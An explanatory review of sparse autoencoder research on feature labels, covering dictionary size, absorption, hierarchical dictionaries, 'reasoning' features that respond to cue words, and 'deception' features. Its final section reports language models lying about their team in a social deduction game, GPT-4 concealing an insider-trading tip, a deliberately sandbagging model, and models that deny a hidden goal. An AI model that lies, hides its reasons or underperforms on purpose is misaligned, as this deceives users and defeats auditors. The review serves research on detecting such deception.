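Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that small dictionaries leave out some features, while large ones contain combinations of simpler features. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would instead contain a model's true features, each with one natural level of generality.

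Researchers compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature makes the reconstruction more accurate, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the information, and the researchers can replace the similar old features with the new one. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature, so small dictionaries miss some information altogether, as well as using broader features.

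Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder could learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, it could learn every combination and use one for each object, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though they contain no new information.

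Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries.

This doesn't prove that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The three descriptions also all fit Max Planck, so identifying Einstein would require further parts. But the example weakens the claim that narrow features are always more basic than general ones. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

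For example, someone counting all blue objects may find one suitable feature in a small dictionary but need to combine three from a larger one. If each of the three fires only on some blue objects, the label "blue" is too broad for it. So failing to find a feature labelled "blue" doesn't show that the model doesn't represent the colour.

### When one general feature costs less than several specific ones

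The sparsity penalty can also favour general features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as apples, bananas and pears. Let v be the direction shared by all fruit. Each kind of fruit has the direction v + αr, where r is different for each kind and α measures how much the kinds differ. The vectors v and r all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

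If three kinds are present at once, the model's activity is

3v + α(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

An autoencoder pays the squared reconstruction error plus a price λ for each active feature. It can represent the activity in two ways:

- Three specific features reconstruct it exactly, at a cost of 3λ.
- One "fruit" feature reconstructs 3v and misses the rest. The squared error is 3α², so the total cost is 3α² + λ.

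The general feature is cheaper if 3α² + λ < 3λ, which means λ > 1.5α². With k kinds present, the same comparison gives

λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

For α = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.375:

| Price per active feature (λ) | Cost of three specific features | Cost of one general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.900 | 1.050 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.450 | 1.350 | 1.200 |

The threshold is 2α² when two kinds are present and approaches α² as the number of kinds grows. With only one kind present, the general feature never gives a lower loss than the specific one, because both options use one feature and only the specific one reconstructs the activity exactly.

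*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that the general feature replaces the specific ones, which is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean. In their sense, an absorbed "fruit" feature would not fire on apples. In the *HiPACE* sense, the "fruit" feature would fire on all three fruits, and there would be no separate "apple" feature. The same penalty can lead to both outcomes, because one "apple" feature is enough when a text involves only apples, but one "fruit" feature can replace several specific ones when several fruits occur together.

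The strongest evidence for the formula comes from artificial data. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this check only compared the two costs, without training an autoencoder. With trained autoencoders, the prediction was close in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the autoencoder kept a general feature alongside specific ones.

The researchers also tested the idea on families of nouns from WordNet in the language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they estimated a threshold and measured how much better the dictionary matched the general direction than the specific ones. Families with a higher threshold should favour specific features, so the two quantities should be negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, on families that the researchers had not used to develop the measure.

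That measure was Zhang and colleagues' second attempt. They had registered a different one in advance and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced the failure to an effect of family size, developed the new measure, and finalized it before scoring the new families. They also found that adding the general or the specific direction to the model's activity had the same median effect on its output, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two levels.

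Neither argument about loss guarantees what training will produce. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features. In most settings, some features occurred only alongside another. For a single pair of this kind, the lowest-loss dictionary contains the general direction and a combined one, like m and m + a in the maths example.

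None of the 200 autoencoders learned such a combined feature, and none recovered all 256 original ones. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no combined features and no full recoveries, although a third of those dictionaries were too small to hold all 256 features. Absorption does occur in autoencoders trained on real language models, so these experiments don't refute Chanin and colleagues' explanation, but they show that training may not find the dictionary with the lowest loss.

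### Matryoshka dictionaries

If each dictionary size has its own faults, one option is to train several sizes together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with nested dictionaries. The smallest might contain the first 1,500 features, the next the first 4,500, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary must reconstruct the model's activity using only its own features, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

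This discourages gaps in a general feature. Suppose "maths" is in the smallest dictionary and "algebra" is only in a larger one. On an algebra text with activity m + a, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if "maths" fires and 2 if it stays silent. "Algebra" can't fill the gap because the smallest dictionary doesn't contain it. But if both features are in the smallest dictionary, they are also together in every larger one, and this argument doesn't rule out absorption between them.

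*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka dictionaries as among the best on several practical tests, such as removing one concept from a model without affecting others. Their results hold steady or improve as the dictionaries grow. However, the same useful features are not guaranteed to reappear when someone trains a new dictionary or changes the number of active features.

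Matryoshka training doesn't remove all gaps either. Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of these dictionaries also falls as they get larger. Their test doesn't show whether the remaining gaps come from absorption or something else.

### Testing whether two features form a parent and a child

A Matryoshka dictionary may contain both "maths" and "algebra", but it doesn't record that one belongs under the other. The usual way to find such pairs is to check whether the general feature (the parent) fires whenever the specific one (the child) does:

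inputs on which both fire ÷ inputs on which the child fires

The pair passes if this share exceeds a chosen threshold. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call the share activation coverage in *Tree SAE*. It is the same as coverage as used so far, except that the inputs on which the parent fires take the place of a description. It also favours breadth, because a feature that fires on every input would pass as the parent of every other feature.

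Cao and colleagues found real cases of this problem. One feature fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but the test classed it as the parent of many specific features. A narrower feature fired on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". The test classed it as the parent of a feature for Monday, which makes sense, but also of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on those words and the test counts any activation above zero.

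The test can also reject genuine pairs. When absorption is complete, the general feature never fires when the specific one does. "Starts with S" and "short" would fail for this reason, so the test is least useful for the pairs that absorption affects most. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking at the autoencoder's weights instead. In their simulation, the weights that determine when the general feature fires had a negative component along the specific property's direction. The specific feature's direction also contained the general one. They note that this pattern could have other causes.

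To exclude unrelated pairs such as time and political parties, Cao and colleagues add a second condition, based on directions. They train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and compare its direction d* with those of the child and the parent:

score = the smaller of d* · d(child) and d* · d(parent)

Each product is close to 1 if the two directions nearly coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is high only if both features help represent the child's concept. The time feature scored high with Monday but much lower with political parties.

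The second condition isn't enough by itself. The probe for Monday was more similar to a feature for number prefixes, such as "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time feature. A test based only on directions would have made "number prefix" Monday's parent, apparently because of the shared spelling. Cao and colleagues therefore require a pair to meet both conditions.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

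Tree SAE assigns parents during training. Each feature below the top level has one parent and can fire only if that parent fires, so it can't fire in its parent's place. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the upper levels must reconstruct the activity without the lower ones, which encourages a parent's direction to contribute to its children's concepts. Training periodically moves unused features to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

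Cao and colleagues compared several types of dictionary, each with about 24,000 features from one layer of GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 frequently firing features from each dictionary, identified their children, and applied a version of the second condition by counting the pairs in which both parent and child were among the five features closest to the probe's direction. The Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than the others.

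This advantage is partly built in, because the training enforces the first condition and encourages the second. Two other results are more informative. The Tree SAE roughly matched Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and splitting, which it was not directly trained to reduce, and it reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. It did slightly worse on combinations such as "blue square".

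The comparison also included a method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that selects active features one after another. Its reconstruction was the most accurate, but it did worse than a standard autoencoder on both absorption and splitting. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that general features have no gaps.

The Tree SAE has more unused features than the other types, and some of its pairs still fail the second condition. A tree also allows only one parent per feature, so "blue square" can't be a child of both "blue" and "square". This structure may be too simple for real models, since Bricken and colleagues found that features could both split and merge from a smaller dictionary to a larger one.

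A reliable pair supplies near-miss counterexamples for the child's label, as in the earlier example of plural nouns in algebra. To test a parent's label, such as "maths", a researcher still needs maths texts on which the parent does not activate, and those have to come from outside the pair.

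## "Reasoning" features that respond to cue words

"Reasoning" and "phrases such as 'let us' and 'therefore'" only partly overlap, because people often reason without those phrases and often use them when they are not reasoning. This differs from "maths" and "algebra", since algebra is part of maths. Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and several studies have reported reasoning features that are more active on such text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or only to the words that accompany it.

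| Text | "Reasoning" predicts | "Cue phrases" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Let us share nine cookies among three friends. Therefore each gets three. | Fires | Fires |
| Nine cookies shared among three friends makes three each. | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Please let us know if you will be late. | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| The museum opens at nine. | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the descriptions. Ma and colleagues accept "reasoning" as a label only if the feature fires on reasoning, still fires when someone rewords the reasoning, and doesn't fire on other text that contains the cue phrases.

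### How a contrast selects features

To find candidates, the researchers compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from a general collection of web text and other writing. The reasoning came from one of two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions. They cut every text to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for several steps of reasoning. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d:

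d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large difference.

This comparison mostly uses texts like those in the first and last rows of the table, where the two descriptions agree. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on every text that contains "let's", and that 30% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others contain it. Its d would be 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.83, so a detector for a single word could easily become a candidate.

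The two groups of text also differ in subject and format. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked features by a similar difference between two classes. One highly ranked feature fired on mathematical symbols, and another on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", along with common function words. The paper doesn't claim that either feature causes reasoning.

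The features selected also depended heavily on the dataset. For the Gemma 3 models, the 100 features selected with maths problems and the 100 selected with general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

### Inserting typical words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues then tested the candidates in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones paired each of the two datasets with seven layers: three from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 3 4B, and one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on the reasoning of a larger model. Six more used Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. The last two repeated one configuration with other ways of ranking features.

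For each feature, the researchers found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding a typical three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect.

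| Largest effect of insertion | Cohen's d | Features out of 100, main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 10–55 |

The paper's abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activate after insertion, a range that combines the first three rows. But a small effect is weak evidence that a feature detects cue words. If activations for altered and unaltered texts were normally distributed with equal spread, then at a d of 0.2 an altered text would have a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.8, it would have a higher activation 71% of the time.

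The results also depend on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates showed a large effect, and in some configurations more than half showed a negligible one.

In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting cue words raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so a minority of very active features probably accounts for much of the match in averages.

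Inserting a few words is enough to activate many of these features, so "reasoning" is too broad a label for them. But the words may not be necessary, since a feature could respond to "therefore" and also to reasoning that doesn't contain it.

### Counterexamples in both directions

For the features that insertion barely affected, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. They tested up to 20 features in each configuration:

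1. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. Such a text counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half of the maximum on the reasoning texts.
3. It also reworded five of the activating reasoning texts. A reworded text counted against the feature if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
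4. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once Gemini had three successful counterexamples of each type.

Two rounds were usually enough. Gemini then judged whether the feature represented reasoning. It rejected all 248 features from the main configurations, 236 of them with high confidence, and all 126 from the others. These are three of the features from Gemma 3 4B:

| Feature | Pattern that Gemini identified | Fires on a text about | Doesn't fire on a text about |
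|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | "First, I need to" | Wiping crumbs off a table | Adding 2 marbles to 7 |
| 13118 | Handling things "separately" or "individually" | Packing fragile china | Counting the time from 10:30 to noon |
| 1148 | Formal words for organising, such as "break down" and "categorize" | A workplace safety manual | Splitting a big task into "smaller bits" |

Feature 1148 is a particularly clear case. It no longer fires when the text is reworded more casually, even though the text still describes breaking a problem into parts.

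Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. Feature 14872 fires on a text in which someone works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the holes near its edge. Gemini counted this as non-reasoning, but it is arguably practical reasoning. Feature 491 doesn't fire on a sentence about the stage of AI development at which ethical risks are greatest. That sentence was meant to preserve the reasoning of the original, but it contains only a conclusion. A label such as "planning in the first person" might fit some of these features better than either "reasoning" or a list of phrases.

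The standard is also very strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each type, and the search stopped after three successes of each. Tian and colleagues found that even features with good labels sometimes fail to fire on texts like their own examples, so a feature that usually tracks reasoning might not pass. The paper doesn't report the procedure's result for a feature with a well-supported label, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it's hard to know how much of the 100% rejection rate comes from the features and how much from the test.

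### Steering experiments that seem to disagree

Ma and colleagues also steered the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. They did this while the model worked on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
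|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls the changes minimal, but steering feature 1053 reduced the GPQA score by 24 percentage points. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering can damage a model's output whatever the feature represents.

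A feature's label may be right even if steering the feature has little effect. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that steering works best on features that influence the output, so a feature could detect reasoning accurately and still have little effect when someone increases its activation.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a more positive conclusion about reasoning features. They studied the same layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as Ma and colleagues, who used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder for that layer. Galichin and colleagues started with ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses unusually often when it reasons, and looked for features that were especially active from two tokens before such a word to three tokens after it. Their score favoured features that responded to many of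 the ten words. After reading examples for the top 200 features, they kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

They steered all 46 features on a set of 500 maths problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, but most made little difference or slightly reduced it. They then tested seven features more fully, using the majority answer from four attempts. All seven raised the AIME score, from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, and six raised the GPQA score, from 50% to between 51% and 54%. Most of the AIME gains were only one or two extra problems.

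The largest AIME gain, four problems, came from raising feature 61104, which they associate with uncertainty. The model wrote slightly shorter answers on all three benchmarks with this feature raised, so longer reasoning can't explain the improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who steered different features in a different model. A feature may respond to cue words and still take part in reasoning. For example, increasing the activation of a feature for "wait" could make the model write that word more often, which could lead it to check its work. "Reasoning" could then describe the feature's effect better than it describes what activates the feature, as with the features described earlier by their outputs.

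*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses this connection by first selecting features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranking them by how well they control the strategy. Steering with these features moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. This suggests that the features are useful for control, but it doesn't show that they fire only when the model reasons.

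### Why a sparsity penalty may favour the cue

A word such as "wait" looks much the same every time, whereas a model can express the same reasoning in many ways. Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to show how an autoencoder might keep the word and lose the rest. They write the activity on a reasoning text as

h = av + bg

Here v is the direction of the cue word and a is its strength. The term bg is everything else about the reasoning. Its total strength is about b, spread randomly over n other directions, so its typical strength along each is b ÷ √n.

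Suppose the dictionary has a feature for every direction. The autoencoder's activations are then those that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times their total size. If all the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the best solution reduces each activation by λ ÷ 2 and sets any activation smaller than λ ÷ 2 to zero.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75, which keeps 56% of its squared strength. The rest of the reasoning does much worse when it is spread over many directions:

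| Number of directions (n) | Typical strength along each | Squared strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2% |

In general, the share kept is at most

√(2 ÷ π) × e^(−u² ÷ 2) ÷ u, where u = λ√n ÷ 2b

so it falls exponentially as n grows. Unlike absorption, this happens without any competition between features.

The conclusion assumes that the different ways of expressing the reasoning share no direction. If a model had one stable direction for "revising a plan", the autoencoder could keep it as easily as the direction for "wait". The argument explains how an autoencoder could keep directions for cue words instead of reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning actually lacks a shared direction. Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

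### Reasoning spread over several features

Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many directions, in which case testing features one at a time would miss it. Other studies have looked at groups of features. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared small Pythia models solving maths problems with and without a chain of thought. They copied the activations of a small set of features from the runs with a chain of thought into the runs without one, and this affected the probability of the answer. This is evidence about the set as a whole, so it doesn't justify labelling each member "reasoning".

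*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained an autoencoder on whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. A small neural network could predict from the features together whether a step was correct. A dictionary of features can therefore contain information about the quality of reasoning even if no single feature does.

Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning and formatting can be hard to separate. They suppressed the three most active features in one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it worked through maths problems. This consistently damaged the model's mathematical notation and its boxing of final answers. Suppressing one of the features also made the reasoning longer and more repetitive. "Reasoning" and "mathematical formatting" would both be incomplete labels for that feature, although suppressing any very active feature might disrupt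 a model's writing in similar ways.

### Detecting a change of plan without the word "wait"

Another possibility is that ordinary autoencoders process too little text at once. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained autoencoders on the averages. In a passage of 128 tokens, a single "wait" contributes less than 1% of the average, while a signal present throughout the passage keeps its full strength.

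The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with five types of reasoning, including backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. A language model wrote 500 passages of each type. The researchers used 400 to choose the best feature and held back the other 100. They set each feature's threshold so that it fired on no more than 5% of ordinary documents. The language model then wrote two new versions of each held-back passage, one that kept the reasoning without the cue words and one that kept cue words without the reasoning. These versions correspond to the two middle rows of the table at the start of this section.

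One feature from an autoencoder trained on averages detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the features from two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected less than 5%. This suggests that the failures Ma and colleagues found may come partly from the type of autoencoder, and that a label such as "backtracking" can describe some features better than a list of words.

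However, the comparison favours the new method because the new passages targeted the token-level features' weaknesses. The instructions for these passages were based on words that had activated those features. One version had to leave the words out, and the other had to include them.

Backtracking was also only one of the five types. Wang and colleagues' overall score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored, so a feature that never fires would score 50%. The token-level autoencoders scored 47% and 26%. Three versions of a related method that also learns to predict the neighbouring passage scored 59% to 64%. These features do better than word detectors, but someone using them to find reasoning would still make many mistakes.

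## "Deception" features that stay silent while a model lies

An auditor who relies on a badly labelled "deception" feature can misjudge whether a model lies, which is more serious than the spoiled study that a bad label on a "reasoning" feature can cause. If the label is broader than the feature, the feature can stay silent during some lies, so the auditor may trust a model that lies. A label narrower than the feature can lead the auditor to accuse an honest model, because the feature also activates on things other than deception.

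### What each labelling error does to an audit

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and the model lies to the user in 50 of them. In 15 of the 50, it lies by making up a story, such as an account of a meeting that never took place. The auditor relies on a feature labelled "deception", which could be any of these three:

| | Fires on 15 lies told in stories | Fires on all 50 lies and 450 pieces of harmless fiction | Fires on 15 lies told in stories and 450 pieces of harmless fiction |
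|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the label | Too broad | Too narrow | Both |
| Coverage of the label | 100% | 10% | 3% |
| Precision of the label | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Lies missed | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| Chance of a lie when the feature is silent | 0.35% | 0% | 0.37% |

When the label is too broad, a silent feature is only weak evidence that the model isn't lying. A random transcript has a 0.5% chance of containing a lie, and this falls only to 0.35% when the feature stays silent. If the model never lies by telling stories, the feature never fires, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

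When the label is too narrow, the feature's firing is weak evidence of a lie, because 450 of the 500 transcripts it fires on contain none. The feature can still serve as a filter, since the auditor has to read only those 500 transcripts to find every lie. But an auditor who takes the label literally will report that the model deceives people in 5% of transcripts instead of 0.5%.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, even in a good detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe that detected false statements by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing such statements. With a stricter threshold that 1% exceeded, it caught 18.9%. If the same rates held for the 10,000 transcripts, the stricter threshold would cut false alarms from about 199 to 100, but it would also cut the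 lies caught from 28 to 9.

Distrusting accurate probe scores can also lead to mistakes. In an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), probe scores correctly pointed to a deliberately underperforming model, but the auditors didn't trust the scores and made worse predictions as a result.

### Lies in a social deduction game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception labels on lies that are easy to identify. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams, and put each model in the same situation:

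1. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win and makes it the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president.
2. A prewritten history covers five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which the model is a candidate.
3. Two of the four other players ask whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.
4. The model writes a speech, which counts as deceptive if it lies about its team.

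All 38 models lied at least once, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama. Each model played only 2 to 30 times, so the rates for individual models are rough. The lowest reported rate, 2 lies in 10 games for Grok 3, is especially doubtful because only two of the ten game records survived. Lying did not require the political theme, since all six models tested in a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

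The researchers then searched the automatic labels of a dictionary for Gemma 2, using words such as "deception" and "falsehood". They checked whether the features they found fired on lies from the game:

| Feature | Automatic label | Does the label cover a lie about one's team? | Response to the lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | Yes | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | Yes | Mostly silent |
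| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | Yes, in the political version | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | No | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | Yes | Fired reliably |

Feature 10248 did not activate, but this is no evidence against its label, because a speech to other players is not news. The labels of the other three inactive features seem too broad. Feature 5665 may have responded to the secret roles instead of the lie. The researchers could check this with a speech in which the leader confesses.

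DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often the "mostly silent" features fired. It is also unclear whether Gemma read the whole game or only the speech. Without the speaker's assigned role, nothing in the text shows that "I am a Liberal" is a lie. The researchers report that features were similarly silent on lies from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of an insider tip. But Gemma was only reading those lies, so a feature for Gemma's own lying would not be expected to fire.

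### Adjusting more than 100 features

The researchers next tried to change how Llama 3.3 70B behaved in the Snails and Slugs version. They used a dictionary from the company Goodfire and picked more than 100 features whose labels related to deception, lying, secrecy or identity. They could set each feature anywhere from −1, which suppresses it completely, to +1, its maximum.

Suppressing any one of the deception features did not make the model tell the truth. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both −1 and +1. By contrast, adjusting a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them. The researchers found three exceptions to the general failure:

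- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying, but it made the text much less coherent.
- Raising "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Raising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

These results are weaker evidence about the labels than they first seem. Suppressing a feature that is already silent changes nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the Llama features also seldom fired, but they describe individual activations only for Gemma. Steering an accurate lie feature may also have little effect, as with the reasoning features.

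*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same model in a similar game, Among Us, in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors with an honesty direction cut their share of wins from 51% to 5% with one method and to 20% with another. Wins measure lying only indirectly, but neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop.

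### The insider-trading comparison

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 insider-trading prompts using phrases from the earlier GPT-4 study and sorted a 70B Llama model's responses into three groups. "Engagement" meant that the model made the trade, "helpful" that it found the trade without making it, and "refusal" covered everything else. They then ranked features by

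| average activation on engagement − average activation on refusal |

The activations formed visibly separate clusters for engagement and refusal. This happened with dictionaries for both an 8B and a 70B Llama model.

However, the two groups don't correspond to lies and honest answers, because a model can make an illegal trade openly, or refuse to trade while lying about something else. The features that differed most in the 8B dictionary were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Such features would differ between responses that place a trade and responses that don't.

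The result shows that features can separate two kinds of response to a trading prompt, but not that they contain a signal of deception that the labels missed. A direct comparison would require applying the same method to honest and dishonest speeches in the game.

### Three explanations for the silence

The silent features might respond to talk about deception, such as a news report about a fraud, rather than to lying itself. They might instead respond to lying but miss some cases, for example because of absorption. Or the model might have no single representation of deception and use different features for different kinds of lie.

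The game's prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and mentions lying repeatedly. Features for talk about deception should therefore fire on the prompt, even if they don't fire on the speech. Recording activations separately for the prompt and the speech would be an easy first check of this.

A fuller test needs several kinds of lie and a set of near-miss counterexamples. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) suggest what to include among the counterexamples. They exclude honest mistakes, clearly marked fiction, explanations of someone else's deceptive plan and open refusals to share information. The three explanations make different predictions:

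| Test | Talk about deception | Gaps | No single representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation of a fraud | Features fire | Features stay silent | Features stay silent |
| Several kinds of lie, none mentioning deception | Features stay silent | A general feature fires on most kinds, and specific ones fire in its gaps | Different features fire on different kinds |
| Probe trained on some kinds of lie and tested on others | No clear prediction | Works | Fails |

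The last test is needed because a feature with gaps and a feature for one kind of lie can look alike. The result could also be mixed, for instance if a model represents each kind of lie separately and has another feature for deception as a topic.

### Why true examples are hard to certify

All of these tests require examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three obstacles to getting such examples.

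Some deceptive behaviour is only a learned response. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. To show that deception is strategic, researchers would have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.

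A model may also be playing a role. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect prompts from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, to appear in real use. The larger, newer models generally found most of the prompts unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher.

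Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini's answers rarely contradicted this under ordinary questioning. "I am Qwen" might then be a mistake rather than a lie.

*The Secret Agenda* is especially open to the role-play objection, because its prompt tells the model to win a game against scripted players. If the model treats what it says as a move in the game, a feature for real attempts to deceive someone could correctly stay inactive. The labels would then be right, and the error would be in treating the game as a test of real deception.

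One way to avoid the problem of intent is to look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence about belief: clear evidence in the transcript, what the model says when it has no incentive to lie, and what its training must have taught it. By this definition, a bluff in a game counts as a knowing falsehood whether or not it fools anyone. Smith and colleagues warn that beliefs remain hard to establish, and that even when they are established, it is unclear whether role-play should count.

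Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the supposed beliefs. They then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. Three detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these 13. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

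### The same words as a lie and as the truth

A lie and an honest answer with identical wording make the closest possible counterexamples. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, a probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The probe combines activity from many words and several layers, so its success doesn't mean that any single feature could do the same.

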